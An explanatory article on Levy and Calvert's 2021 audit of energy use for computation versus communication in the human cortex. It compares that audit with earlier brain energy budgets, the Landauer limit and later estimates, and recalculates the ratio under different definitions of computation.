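# The Levy–Calvert estimate of energy for communication and computation in the human cortex

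## Brain energy budgets and Levy's earlier theory, 2001–2019

In 2021 William Levy and Victoria Calvert estimated that the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, uses about 0.1 watts for computation and about 3.5 watts for communication, or 35 times as much. They drew on twenty years of attempts to work out how much energy each process in a brain cell uses, and on a theory of what a neuron computes that Levy had developed with the engineer Toby Berger.

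### The price of a spike

A neuron is a cell that receives signals on branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own along another fibre, the axon. At rest, the inside of its membrane is roughly 70 millivolts below the outside, and the cell contains few sodium ions and many potassium ions. When input raises this voltage to a threshold, sodium channels open, sodium rushes in, and a brief electrical pulse, called an action potential or spike, travels down the axon. At synapses, the junctions with other neurons, the spike may release a packet of chemical transmitter, which in the cortex is usually glutamate. The glutamate opens channels that let sodium into the receiving neuron. A synaptic event is one successful transmission across one synapse.

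The ions move down their electrochemical gradients, so these currents use no metabolic energy while they flow. Afterwards, a pump in the membrane uses energy to carry the sodium back out. For every three sodium ions it expels and two potassium ions it takes in, the pump uses one molecule of ATP, the molecule that delivers usable energy inside cells. The number of ATP molecules used is therefore approximately the number of sodium ions divided by three.

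That conversion lets researchers estimate a typical cell's energy use from the bottom up. They use the cell's anatomy to work out how many ions cross its membrane in each process, convert those numbers to ATP and add them up. Attwell and Laughlin (2001) did this for rodents in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*. (Grey matter holds the cell bodies, dendrites and synapses; white matter is mostly long-distance axons.) Their typical neuron has 4 cm of very thin axon, and a spike that sweeps through the axon, cell body and dendrites needs at least 288 million sodium ions. They multiplied this by four, because inward sodium and outward potassium currents overlap and partly cancel, then converted the result to 384 million ATP per spike. The synapses used nearly as much. A spike reaches about 8,000 terminals, and they assumed that a quarter of these release a packet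 of glutamate. Each release uses 164,000 ATP, mostly to pump ions back out of the receiving neuron.

With neurons firing four times a second, action potentials took 47% of the signalling energy and the postsynaptic effects of glutamate took 34%. Maintaining the resting potential, a standing voltage that the pump keeps restoring as it leaks away, took another 13%, and recycling glutamate took 3%. Signalling used a total of 30 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute. Measurements of glucose use in rat cortex imply a total energy use of 33 to 50, and the difference roughly matches what cells need for upkeep such as making proteins.

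The total can match measurements even if the split between processes is wrong, and estimates of the split have since changed considerably. The factor of four for sodium entry came from the squid giant axon, but in mammalian cortical neurons sodium entry is only 1.24 times the minimum. *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) used this lower figure, which reduced the share for action potentials from 47% to 21% and raised the share for postsynaptic receptors from 34% to 50%. The total, including upkeep, fell to 27, slightly below the measured range. On the other hand, according to the review *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, the budgets may have underestimated the energy used to recycle the packets that hold the transmitter.

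Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, scaled up the rodent figures to the human cortex. Human neurons have longer fibres and, by Lennie's estimate, about 17,500 synapses each, which raises the energy used per spike to 2.4 billion ATP molecules. Of this, 52% goes to the voltage changes that synaptic events produce in receiving neurons and 33% to the axon. Lennie then estimated the average firing rate from measured glucose consumption, which sets the total energy available to the cortex (44% of the whole brain's energy, by this estimate). Upkeep uses about half of the cortex's energy, and maintaining resting potentials uses 28% in neurons and 10% in glia, the supporting cells. The remaining 13% or so can support an average of 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. Even with assumptions chosen to minimise the energy per spike, the rate rose no higher than 0.94.

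Yu, Herman and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the gray and white matter energy budgets of human brain function*, combined a bottom-up audit with metabolic measurements in humans and rats. They assigned about 70% of the energy of the awake, resting cortex to signalling and 30% to everything else, with nearly the reverse in white matter. They estimated a rate of about 1.2 signals per second for the human cortex, more than seven times Lennie's estimate. Both rates are inferred from metabolism, and the gap between them suggests that the method only loosely constrains human firing rates, on which most of the signalling cost depends.

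All of these audits divide energy use by cellular process. The entry for postsynaptic receptors, for example, records which ions the pump has to move, but not whether moving them serves computation or communication. Lennie's title uses the word "computation", and the 2012 title "neural computation", but neither paper separates computing from communicating. Counting the receiving side of the synapse as computation and the spike as communication, and leaving out the resting potential, would give a ratio of computation to communication of 0.7 to 1 for the 2001 audit and 2.4 to 1 for the 2012 revision. Neither is close to Levy and Calvert's 1 to 35. Deriving such a ratio first requires a view of what a neuron computes and where in the cell it does so.

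### The Landauer limit and the expensive neuron

Levy proposed one such view in 2014, in response to an awkward comparison with physics. Erasing a bit of information must release some heat, and the least amount, which takes its name from the physicist Rolf Landauer, is kT ln 2. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature the limit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. (Jacob Cannell, a writer on the forum LessWrong, later used the same limit to argue about how close the brain comes to the best that physics allows.)

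Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014), in *Neural Computation at the Thermal Limit*, also derived the figure from communication theory. Claude Shannon's formula for a channel of bandwidth B and signal power P, with thermal noise as the only disturbance, gives a capacity of

B log₂(1 + P/(BkT)) bits per second.

Divide by P, let the signal become very weak, and the result tends to 1/(kT ln 2) bits per joule.

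The limit applies to a neuron because firing erases a record. The membrane is a capacitor, and each synaptic event adds a little to the charge it stores, so the voltage reflects the total input since the last spike. That record is lost when the voltage returns to rest after the next spike.

To see what this costs, Levy and colleagues took a membrane of 300 picofarads that rests at −66 millivolts and fires at −50. The energy on a capacitor is half the capacitance times the square of the voltage, and they charged the neuron for the difference between the two states:

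½ × (3 × 10⁻¹⁰) × (0.066² − 0.050²) ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per spike.

They assumed that a spike carries six bits, which gives 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per bit. They reported this as 17 million times kT ln 2, though their rounded figures give a value closer to 16 million.

This estimate leaves out inhibition, the input that drains charge away. By the paper's figures, 25 synaptic events would make a resting neuron fire if it received no inhibition, but a cortical neuron receives about 2,500 between spikes. This difference raises the energy used another hundredfold, to more than a billion times the limit. This was a serious problem for Levy because his approach assumes that natural selection has pushed neurons towards using as little energy per bit as possible.

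### Drawing the line inside the neuron

Levy and colleagues answered by narrowing what counts as computation. They regarded the axon's role in communication as uncontroversial, then divided up the rest of the cell. In their scheme, a synaptic event is a message, the dendrites and cell body are the communication channel that carries it, and computation happens only at the initial segment, the short stretch at the start of the axon where the spike begins. The sodium channels there have charged parts that shift across the membrane as the voltage rises, and the neuron fires once enough of them have shifted. Levy and colleagues treated the adding up of these activated channels as the computation.

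The energy shares follow from a ratio of capacitances. The paper counts 750 sodium channels at the initial segment, each with 5.2 elementary charges to move, half of which have moved by the time the neuron reaches threshold. That much charge at about 52 millivolts is equivalent to a capacitance of 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ farads, compared with 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads for the whole membrane. Computation therefore gets 0.002% of the energy and communication gets 99.998%. These shares cover only energy from synaptic activation and exclude transmitter release, the spike and the axon, so they are not comparable with the 2021 ratio of 35 to 1.

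Even under this narrower definition, shifting all those charges takes 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per bit, some 900 times the limit of kT ln 2. Levy and colleagues therefore narrowed the definition again, to the last single shift that tips the neuron over threshold, which takes 2.1 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. They equate this with 5.6 kT ln 2, though it is closer to 7. Either figure is near the minimum energy for six bits, but the comparison holds only if this one molecular event accounts for nearly all the information in the spike. They conjecture that it does, reasoning that if a neuron discounts older input, the last five or so synaptic events, arriving within about 125 microseconds, determine exactly when it fires.

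They made another comparison that supported the same conclusion. If 5,000 synaptic events together raise the voltage by 16 millivolts, each contributes 3.2 microvolts on average, which is close to the random thermal fluctuation of about 3.8 microvolts on the same membrane. They allowed that this was perhaps "too good to be true". The 3.2 microvolts is the average contribution of an event after inhibition has cancelled most of its effect. If there were no inhibition and 25 events were enough to reach threshold, each would contribute 640 microvolts, far above the thermal noise.

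How close the neuron comes to the limit depends almost entirely on the definition of computation. Levy and colleagues granted that charging the membrane and scaling the sum down by inhibition are also computation, and they called their own narrower definition an extreme viewpoint. If charging the membrane is counted, the full factor of 17 million applies again.

They also addressed the objection that evolution would have had little reason to perfect a process that accounts for 0.002% of the energy. They speculated that the first neurons, some 600 million years ago, probably had very few synapses and no long dendrites, so computation then used a much larger share of the energy and selection could act on it. The paper presents no direct evidence for this.

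### The neuron as an estimator

Two years later, Levy, Berger and Sungkar (2016) set out a theory in *Neural computation from first principles* that does not use the molecular argument. It starts from the conjecture that a neuron's output conveys information about a hidden quantity, λ, which in the simplest case is the overall rate at which the neuron's inputs drive it. The neuron cannot measure λ directly. It receives synaptic events that arrive at random with that average rate, adds them up until it reaches threshold, and fires. Every spike has the same size and shape, so a receiving neuron can use only the time since the previous spike, the interpulse interval t. The best estimate of λ is a constant divided by t, so a shorter interval indicates a higher λ.

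One can judge how hard it is raining in much the same way, by timing how long a cup takes to fill. A larger cup gives a more reliable answer and takes more rain. For a neuron the size of the cup is N, the number of synaptic events needed to fire it once, and each event costs energy. In the simplest version, with no inhibition and with all events equal,

N = (E − E₀)/μ,

where E is the energy available per spike, E₀ the fixed cost of producing and sending the spike, and μ the cost of one synaptic event. The mean squared error of the estimate (of the logarithm of λ, in this version) is then roughly 1/N. Double the energy spent on synaptic events and the error halves. A more realistic version, with inhibition and synapses of unequal strength, behaves in nearly the same way.

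The paper uses physicist E. T. Jaynes's maximum entropy method to find how the intervals should be distributed. Among all the probability distributions that satisfy given constraints, the method picks the one that adds no further assumptions. The constraints here concern average energy use and the accuracy of the estimate. In the fullest version, they also require each value of λ to occur with a frequency proportional to 1/λ between a lower and an upper bound. Bits per joule is then the average amount, in bits, by which an interval narrows down the probable values of λ for a neuron that receives it, divided by E. Levy and colleagues describe the result as an optimal bits-per-joule neuron, though strictly they maximize entropy within a given energy budget.

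This follows from a trade-off between synaptic and axonal energy. Information grows only with the logarithm of N, while synaptic energy use grows in direct proportion to N. By the 2014 paper's rule of thumb, ½ log₂ N, six bits take about 4,100 active synapses and seven would take about 16,400. Firing early, on little input, therefore uses less synaptic energy per bit. But every spike uses E₀ however few events came before it, so a neuron that fires too readily keeps spending axonal energy to send poor estimates. The more energy the axon uses, the more input it is worth gathering before firing.

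For simplicity, the theory assumes that λ stays constant throughout each interval, and its worked models add synaptic events linearly, so early events count as much as late ones. This is hard to reconcile with the 2014 conjecture that the last five events carried nearly all the information. The theory also counts the energy of synaptic events as part of computation, because every event now contributes to the estimate and improves its accuracy. The 2014 paper had assigned 99.998% of that energy to communication. Communication now falls mainly under E₀, most of which goes to the axon.

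The 2016 theory also relates quantities that anatomists and physiologists can measure. In one example, a neuron has 4,000 inputs that each fire eight times a second, and half the transmissions fail, so it receives an average of 16,000 synaptic events per second. If its threshold equals 500 events and inhibition cancels half the excitation, λ has to range between about 2,500 and 50,000 events per second. Such examples encouraged Levy and colleagues to think that the theory could relate the number of synapses on a neuron to its firing rate. The examples used round numbers and expressed energy in units of one synaptic event rather than in joules.

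## The Levy–Calvert audit of 2021

Levy and Calvert set out to add energy values in joules to the theory. In *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* (2021), they define neural computation, write a function for it that includes a limit on energy, and look for the most efficient value of N, the number of synaptic events per spike. The function requires separate energy values for computation and communication, so they did their own audit of energy use in the human cortex.

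### What goes in each category

Computation is again the neuron's estimate of the hidden variable λ, which it encodes in an interpulse interval. Communication carries the result to other neurons, and Levy and Calvert count both action potentials and transmitter release as part of it. They estimate that a third category, the growth and upkeep of synapses, takes 27% of the cortex's power. This work includes making new membrane, moving materials through the cell and assembling actin, the protein that forms a synapse's internal scaffolding.

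Levy and Calvert draw the line between communication and computation within each synapse. Communication includes running the axon terminal, releasing transmitter and recycling used transmitter packets. The currents that the transmitter sets off in the receiving neuron count as computation, as in the 2016 theory.

The energy used to maintain the resting potential, as charge leaks across the membrane, is harder to classify. In 2016 Levy and colleagues grouped the energy for the axon's leak with that for maintenance and construction, as energy use that simply increases with time, and left the group out of the neuron's optimization. They assigned it to whatever part of the brain controls how long a decision takes, such as how long the eyes rest on one spot, since a neuron may fire many times in that period.

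An audit of the whole cortex has to include the energy spent on the leak. If computation, communication, and synapse growth and upkeep cover the cortex's whole ATP budget, the first two make up 73% of it. They come to 3.6 watts, so the budget is about 4.9 watts, of which growth and upkeep take 1.3. Lennie had estimated that the resting potentials of neurons use 28% of the cortex's energy, which would be about 1.4 watts of this budget, or fourteen times the estimate for computation. Unless Levy and Calvert put the leak far lower than Lennie did, nearly all of it has to count as communication or upkeep. If it all counts as communication, removing it would cut the ratio of communication to computation from 35 to about 21.

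### From 20 watts to 0.1

The 20 watts often quoted for the brain is the chemical energy in the glucose it consumes, though other estimates are nearer 17. Cells cannot use glucose directly to pump ions, so they first burn it to make ATP. By textbook values, a mole of glucose releases about 2,870 kilojoules and yields some 30 moles of ATP, which deliver about 1,500 kilojoules inside a cell. The rest, nearly half, immediately becomes heat. So 17 to 20 watts of glucose provides roughly 9 to 10.5 watts of ATP.

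The cortex shares this with the rest of the brain. At Lennie's figure of 44%, it would receive 3.9 to 4.6 watts, a little less than the 4.9 watts that the three categories imply. The estimates agree fairly well, considering how rough the percentages are.

Computation uses 0.1 watts, about 2% of the cortex's ATP. That is 0.5% of the familiar 20 watts, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The 20 watts is the glucose energy consumed by the whole brain, while the 0.1 watts is the ATP energy used for one activity in the cortex. Supplying that ATP takes almost 0.2 watts of glucose. The 0.1 watts also excludes the energy needed to send results from one neuron to another.

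### What the figure implies for one synapse

No instrument can record the energy that a cortex uses for computation, so an audit estimates it by multiplying the number of neurons, their firing rate, the number of synaptic events per spike, and the energy per event. The number of events per spike depends on how many synapses a neuron has and how often a spike releases transmitter. The human cortex has about 19 billion neurons. Estimates of the other quantities vary a good deal, partly because some come from rodents.

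| Quantity | Estimates |
|---|---|
| Spikes per neuron per second | 0.16 (Lennie, human); 1.2 (Yu and colleagues, human); 4 (Attwell and Laughlin, rodent) |
| Synapses per neuron | 17,500 (Lennie, human); 8,000 (Attwell and Laughlin, rodent); 5,000 (Levy and colleagues in 2014, rat) |
| Share of transmissions that succeed | one quarter (Attwell and Laughlin); one half (Levy and colleagues in 2016, as an example) |
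| ATP molecules per synaptic event | 164,000 (Attwell and Laughlin, including a small amount for the sending side) |

The estimate of 0.1 watts for computation depends heavily on these choices. If neurons fire 1.2 times a second and each spike takes 2,500 synaptic events, the higher of Levy and Calvert's two values for N, then 0.1 watts gives each neuron 4.4 × 10⁻¹² joules for computation per spike, or about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per event. That is the energy from 21,000 molecules of ATP, an eighth of the number in the rodent budget. With the rodent figure, computation would use nearly 0.8 watts.

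But a lower firing rate would remove the discrepancy. At Lennie's 0.16 spikes per second, the same 0.1 watts would allow 158,000 molecules per event, almost exactly the rodent figure. Lennie's own audit, however, gives about 0.3 watts because it assumes more synaptic activity per spike. It attributes 13% of the cortex's 4.9 watts to spiking, and 52% of that to the receiving side of synapses.

So even people who accept Levy and Calvert's definition of computation could reasonably arrive at a figure for computation several times higher than theirs. If communication stayed at 3.5 watts, 0.3 watts for computation would lower the ratio to between 11 and 12, and 0.8 watts would lower it to between 4 and 5. Communication would still use more energy than computation, and that conclusion looks much more secure than the ratio of 35.

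### The best number of synaptic events

Levy and Calvert also use the audit to predict how many synapses a cortical neuron should have, based on the energy the cortex uses. They optimize their function over a variable proportional to that number.

The link between N and the number of synapses comes from a 2014 argument by Levy and colleagues. Cortical neurons mostly receive input from one another, so it is reasonable to assume that a neuron and its inputs fire at the same average rate. Each input then fires once, on average, between two successive spikes of the receiving neuron. A neuron with 10,000 inputs therefore receives an average of 10,000 spikes per interval, whatever the shared firing rate. If a quarter of these spikes trigger the release of transmitter, N is 2,500. At the same success rate, an N of 2,000 corresponds to 8,000 synapses.

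The rule gives ½ log₂ N bits because four times as many events halve the typical error, and halving the error adds one bit. The exact number of bits also depends on how widely λ can vary. For the twentyfold range in one of the 2016 examples, it is about half a bit less than the rule gives.

A simplified version of the optimization combines this rule with the costs in the 2016 theory, E₀ for each spike and μ for each synaptic event:

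bits per joule = ½ log₂ N / (E₀ + μN).

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best N satisfies

E₀/μ = N(ln N − 1).

When N is 2,500, the right-hand side is about 17,000. Gathering 2,500 events before firing is therefore worthwhile if the fixed energy of a spike equals the energy used by about 17,000 events. If that fixed energy doubles, the best N rises to about 4,600.

The result depends on which energy uses rise with N, and the division between computation and communication does not tell us which ones do. Transmitter release counts as communication, yet every additional synaptic event requires another release. Extra synapses may also need extra axon to reach them. We can see the effect by treating Levy and Calvert's totals as the energy use of a neuron with an N of 2,500 and putting them into the simplified formula in different ways.

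| Costs that rise with N | Fixed costs | Best N |
|---|---|---|
| Computation, 0.1 W | All communication, 3.5 W | 10,600 |
| Computation and about a tenth of communication, 0.46 W | The rest of communication, 3.14 W | 2,500 |
| Computation and half of communication, 1.85 W | Half of communication, 1.75 W | 460 |
| Computation and synapse growth and upkeep, 1.4 W | All communication, 3.5 W | 1,050 |

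The totals for computation and communication are the same in every row, so the ratio stays at 35 to 1 while the best N changes more than twentyfold. Conversely, relabelling transmitter release as computation would lower the ratio but leave the best N unchanged, because the energy used for release would still rise with the number of events. Although the prediction and the ratio come from the same audit, confirming one would give only limited support to the other.

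Levy and Calvert report two predictions of N, 2,500 and 2,000, the second 20% lower than the first. They are impressively close given how uncertain the inputs are, and perhaps closer than the theory gives reason to expect. In the simplified version, a neuron built for an N of 2,500 would lose only 0.3% of its bits per joule by firing after 2,000 events, and about 4% by firing after 1,000 or 5,000. Natural selection would therefore only weakly favor one number in that range over another, unless very small energy savings matter a great deal to an animal.

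The agreement does show that one set of assumptions can produce a plausible cortical neuron, and the table shows that it could have failed. A harder test would use many kinds of neuron. Levy and colleagues proposed something like this in 2016, noting that evolution has already produced neurons with different characteristics across species and brain regions. The theory predicts how one measurable quantity should change with another, such as energy use with the range of λ. For instance, a neuron whose axon uses an unusually large amount of energy should gather more input before it fires. A lucky choice of input values for the calculation would be less likely to produce such a pattern across many cell types than to produce a single value of N.

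### A hundred million times the ideal

Although 0.1 watts is small, Levy and Calvert find that a neuron's computation uses about 10⁸ times as much energy per bit as the physical ideal. The figures above give a similar ratio. At 4.4 × 10⁻¹² joules per spike and 5.6 bits from 2,500 events, a neuron uses 7.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules per bit, about 270 million times the Landauer limit of 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Part of this excess comes from the method of estimation. A neuron that gets 5.6 bits from 2,500 events uses about 440 events per bit, and would do so even if its synapses were perfect. Levy and colleagues made a similar point in 2014, when they calculated that a neuron adding up 5,000 inputs would, at best, use about a hundred times kT, the basic unit of thermal energy.

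The synapses account for the rest. Each synaptic event uses about 600,000 times the Landauer limit, because the pump has to expel tens of thousands of sodium ions. One molecule of ATP delivers nearly thirty times the limit.

In 2014, Levy closed a similar gap by counting only the last molecular shift before a spike. The 2021 definition includes every synaptic event that goes into the estimate, so the gap returns. Adding the 3.5 watts used for communication would widen it to a factor of about 10¹⁰.

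*Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* (2026) reaches a very different result. It puts the power that the brain uses for computing and communication at about 3 watts and its Landauer limit at 2.37 watts, which would make the brain 79% efficient. The power is close to Levy and Calvert's total of 3.6 watts, so nearly all of the disagreement is about how much information the brain erases. The 2026 paper assumes that each new set of inputs creates a new stretch of electrical waveform and thereby erases the old one. A limit of 2.37 watts corresponds to erasing about 8 × 10²⁰ bits per second, whereas Levy and Calvert's neurons, firing 1.2 times a second with 5.6 bits per spike, would produce about 1.3 × 10¹¹ bits per second.

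The larger number is difficult to believe. Divided among the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons, it comes to nearly ten billion bits per second each. By the 2014 figures, thermal noise varies a neuron's voltage by about 3.8 microvolts, which leaves about 4,200 distinguishable steps between rest and threshold, or 12 bits. To erase ten billion bits per second, the neuron would have to replace its voltage with a completely new one about 800 million times a second, but real membranes take milliseconds to charge. The 2026 paper does describe its limit as only a rough reference.

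The number of operations that the cortex performs on 0.1 watts also depends on what counts as an operation. With the same firing rate and an N of 2,500, the cortex handles about 6 × 10¹³ synaptic events per second and produces about 2 × 10¹⁰ interpulse intervals, each a finished estimate. Counting synaptic events instead of intervals gives an efficiency per operation 2,500 times as high.

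## How neuroscientists have received and used the estimate, 2021–2026

PNAS published Levy and Calvert's paper with a commentary, "Brain power" (2021), by the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian. He welcomed the paper's division of energy use by function, where earlier audits had divided it by cellular process. In his account, communication moves information from one place to another without changing it, as the optic nerve does with signals from the eye. Computation turns an input into a different output, as when a cell in the visual cortex signals that a horizontal bar is present. He also accepted the paper's treatment of the neuron as an estimator, because he thought this view was general enough to include rival views, such as the neuron as a logic gate.

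The leak across the resting membrane is hard to classify, but Balasubramanian's commentary helps by listing the axon's resting potential under communication, along with spikes and the recycling of transmitter packets. Lennie puts the leak at 1.4 watts, and removing that from the communication total would cut the ratio of communication to computation from 35 to 21. Georgiev, Kolev and colleagues (2020), in *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex*, put the leak at only 0.36 watts for all the neurons in the human cortex, and removing that instead would cut the ratio to 31.

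Balasubramanian called the 35-fold gap startling but thought it was implicit in Attwell and Laughlin's budget, in which spikes and their postsynaptic effects use most of the energy. That budget supports him less than he suggests, because the postsynaptic effects are currents that Levy and Calvert count as computation rather than communication.

He interpreted the 27% of cortical power that goes to growing and maintaining synapses as largely energy used for learning. Some of it surely is, but synapses replace their membrane and actin even when an animal isn't learning. Howarth and colleagues assigned a similar share of cortical energy, 25%, to housekeeping, which includes replacing large molecules and moving materials along axons. Neither estimate shows how much of this energy goes to storing new memories and how much to maintaining existing synapses.

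Balasubramanian also compared the audit with Lennie's, and called for a closer look at what counts as computation and at what living cells require. As of December 2026, there seems to be no independent replication of the audit in the scientific literature and no paper that criticises it directly, so any test of it has to rely on related work.

### Recalculating the ratio

The total is the easiest part to check. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) divides the energy use of the primate cortex by its number of synapses to get 160,000 to 280,000 ATP molecules per synapse per second. For 19 billion neurons with 10,000 synapses each, that is 2.5 to 4.4 watts. Georgiev and colleagues calculated 4.4 watts from glucose consumption. Both results are reasonably close to the 4.9 watts that Levy and Calvert's categories imply, but neither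 shows how the total is divided between computation and communication.

Levy and Calvert revised their division of energy between computation and communication within about a year. In their 2020 preprint, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, they estimated that computation uses 0.2 watts and communication a little over 20 times as much. In the published version, they halved the estimate for computation to 0.1 watts and raised the communication-to-computation ratio to 35.

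A comparison with Lennie's budget suggests that most of the uncertainty is in the energy used by receiving neurons. If neurons fire 1.2 times a second, as Yu and colleagues estimated, Levy and Calvert's 3.5 watts comes to 1.8 billion ATP per spike, or 1.1 billion after subtracting Lennie's figure for the leak. That is fairly close to Lennie's 0.8 billion for the axon. For voltage changes in receiving neurons, Lennie's figure is 1.25 billion ATP per spike, whereas Levy and Calvert's 0.1 watts comes to about 53 million, less than a twentieth as much.

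Attwell and Laughlin's energy per synaptic event falls between these two, and at that value synaptic events in the human cortex would use 0.78 watts. According to the breakdown in Howarth and colleagues, about 85% of synaptic energy goes to the receiving neuron and the rest to releasing and recycling transmitter. Currents in the receiving neuron would therefore use 0.66 watts, and release and recycling 0.12 watts.

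The table gives the ratio of communication to computation for several definitions of computation. The middle column uses Levy and Calvert's figure for the energy of the receiving currents, and the right-hand column uses the rodent figure. Total communication power, as Levy and Calvert define it, is 3.5 watts throughout.

| What counts as computation | Receiving currents use 0.1 W | Receiving currents use 0.66 W |
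|---|---|---|
| Receiving currents (Levy and Calvert) | 35 | 5.3 |
| Receiving currents, with the leak (1.4 W) left out of communication | 21 | 3.2 |
| Receiving currents, transmitter release and recycling | 15 | 4.3 |
| Only the charges that shift in sodium channels where the spike begins | 1.8 million | about 300,000 |

The last row applies the narrow definition that Levy and colleagues used in 2014.

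Changing the energy of the receiving currents alters the ratio by a factor of three to seven, a range that better measurements could narrow. The choice of definition has a much larger effect, altering the ratio by a factor of more than 100,000, and no measurement could show which definition is right. The firing rate affects the ratio less than it affects the estimates in watts, because a neuron that fires more often uses more energy both to send spikes and to receive them.

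Communication uses more energy than computation in every row, but that need not hold for every part of the brain or every way of dividing the energy budget. Howarth and colleagues estimated that postsynaptic receptors in the grey matter of the rodent cortex use more energy than spikes, transmitter release and recycling combined. In the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, they estimated that receptors use 22% of signalling energy and the other three processes 24%. Resting potentials use the remaining 54%, mostly because the cerebellum's very numerous granule cells have long, thin axons to maintain. Communication in the cerebellum therefore uses about as much energy as computation if resting potentials are left out, and 3.5 times as much if they are counted entirely as communication.

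White matter may explain part of the difference from Levy and Calvert's estimate. Their preprint refers to long-distance communication, much of which runs through white matter, and a grey-matter budget excludes it.

### Dendrites that compute and axons that filter

The Levy–Calvert estimate treats computation and communication as happening on opposite sides of a synapse. This simplifies real neurons, because many dendrites contain voltage-sensitive channels that let a single branch amplify some combinations of inputs and ignore others before any signal reaches the cell body. The division still mostly holds, since Levy and Calvert already count the currents in dendrites as computation. If dendrites do more with those currents than add them up, the cortex gets more computation for its 0.1 watts, plus whatever energy the extra channels use.

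The harder problem is that dendritic currents also carry signals from one place to another. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, classified the gathering of signals along the dendrites as a form of communication. They did not estimate how much energy it uses in real neurons, partly because they could not separate it from the energy used for computation, since the same sodium ions are involved in both.

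A synapse that has just been active may respond more weakly or more strongly for the next 10 to 100 milliseconds. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, note that this can filter a train of spikes by frequency. Such filtering changes the signal, so it is computation under Balasubramanian's definition, but some of the machinery for it is in the axon terminal, which Levy and Calvert assign to communication. Their figure for computation is so small that reassigning a tenth of the communication energy to it would reduce the ratio of communication to computation from 35 to 7. Reassigning nearly half, about 1.7 watts, would make the two equal.

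The best defense of Levy and Calvert is that their theory separates the energy that improves a neuron's estimate from the energy that delivers it. Filtering at the terminal can then count as preparing the next neuron's input, so they never needed to show that axons leave signals unchanged. This position is coherent, but it works less well for transmitter release, because a neuron cannot receive another event unless some terminal releases another packet. It also makes the ratio depend on one theory of what neurons do, and someone with a different theory could properly arrive at a different number.

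Howarth and colleagues had divided the cerebellum's signalling energy differently in 2012. They followed information through the circuit and attributed 53% of the energy to recoding the incoming signals, 32% to carrying the recoded signals onward, and 15% to the Purkinje cells, which compute the output. That 15% includes the Purkinje cells' own spikes, which Levy and Calvert would count as communication.

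### How a brain can be both 79% efficient and 10⁸ times over the limit

Chiel and colleagues doubt that anyone can state the brain's efficiency exactly until researchers agree on a biological equivalent of the floating-point operation, the unit of arithmetic engineers use to rate computers. They add that the basic unit of neural computation may be smaller than the neuron, perhaps a synapse or an ion channel. Without an agreed unit, estimates of how far the brain is from the Landauer limit can differ enormously.

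The most striking recent estimate is in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, by Jinxuan Ma and Wanlin Guo, which puts the brain's efficiency at 79%, meaning that it uses only 1.26 times its Landauer limit. Their figure of 3 watts for "computing and communication" resembles Levy and Calvert's but does not come from them. Ma and Guo cite Lennie, whose budget covers only the cortex, and apply the figure to a brain of 86 billion neurons.

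The 2.37-watt limit comes from simulations. Ma and Guo modelled small groups of neurons arranged in spheres, a shape that minimised energy use in their calculations. Once started, many of these networks settled into long repeating patterns of voltage, which differed with the starting conditions. Ma and Guo treated the patterns as stored information and converted the activity into floating-point operations, though they acknowledged that the spheres are not well suited to such arithmetic. One conversion method gave the human brain at most 1.72 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, and another gave 6.24 × 10¹⁸.

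The Landauer figure uses the higher estimate. It equals the energy needed to erase 128 bits per operation, the length of two double-precision numbers in a computer. But nothing in a neuron is known to correspond to a 64-bit number. With the lower estimate and the same 128 bits, the limit would be 0.65 watts and the brain would be 22% efficient instead of 79%.

Levy and Calvert found a gap of 10⁸. Using 3 watts instead of 0.1 makes that gap 30 times wider, but by Ma and Guo's estimate the brain erases about six billion times as many bits per second as Levy and Calvert's neurons produce, which nearly closes it. The two results do not contradict each other, because they measure different things. Levy and Calvert's count is closer to what a neuron demonstrably sends, since it starts from spikes and the information their timing could carry. The simulated neurons also behave unlike average cortical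 ones. In a ten-neuron example, they fired 167 times a second, more than a hundred times the average rate that Yu and colleagues inferred from the human cortex's energy supply.

Georgiev and colleagues had already arrived at the Landauer limit in a different way. They proposed that the elementary operation is the movement of a single proton in the voltage sensor of an ion channel, and concluded that the human cortex could perform over 1.2 × 10²¹ such operations per second. Subtracting their figures for resting potentials and glia from 4.4 watts leaves about 3.7 watts, and dividing that by the Landauer limit gives almost exactly the same number. They therefore seem to have assumed perfect efficiency rather than demonstrated it. Their result is better understood as an upper bound on what the cortex could do, which is how they describe it.

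*How does the brain do more with less energy?* (Wang, 2026), a commentary on Ma and Guo's work, repeats the 1.26 figure and concludes that the brain may have almost reached its limit of efficiency, while chips, whose energy use is about 10⁹ times their limit, have much room to improve. The conclusion about chips may well be right, but it depends on how far chips are from their limit, and would be the same if the brain's energy use were 10⁸ times its own limit.

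### What engineers take from the ratio

The finding that communication uses far more energy than computation appeals to people who design AI systems, because moving data also takes a lot of energy in computers. Wu and colleagues cite biological evidence that sending signals along axons uses much more energy than local computation, and they ask whether artificial networks could save energy by imitating dendrites. They took ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, and gave each artificial neuron several branches that process their inputs separately before passing on one combined output. With the number of adjustable parameters held constant, a network with a quarter as many neurons, and therefore fewer outputs to move between layers, recognised images about as well as the original. The same pattern held after they removed 85% of the connections.

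The brain's ratio of communication to computation energy supports Wu and colleagues' design only by analogy. The stronger argument comes from chips. According to figures they quote, fetching two 32-bit numbers from memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. The case for their design would still hold if the cortical ratio were 5. They measured communication by counting neurons and how far signals travel, so the energy saving on a real machine has yet to be shown.

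In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) argue that AI systems that handle text, images and sound should use language to communicate with the outside world, but not as their internal representation. They cite the 35-fold ratio in arguing that the brain's energy needs force it to compress information.

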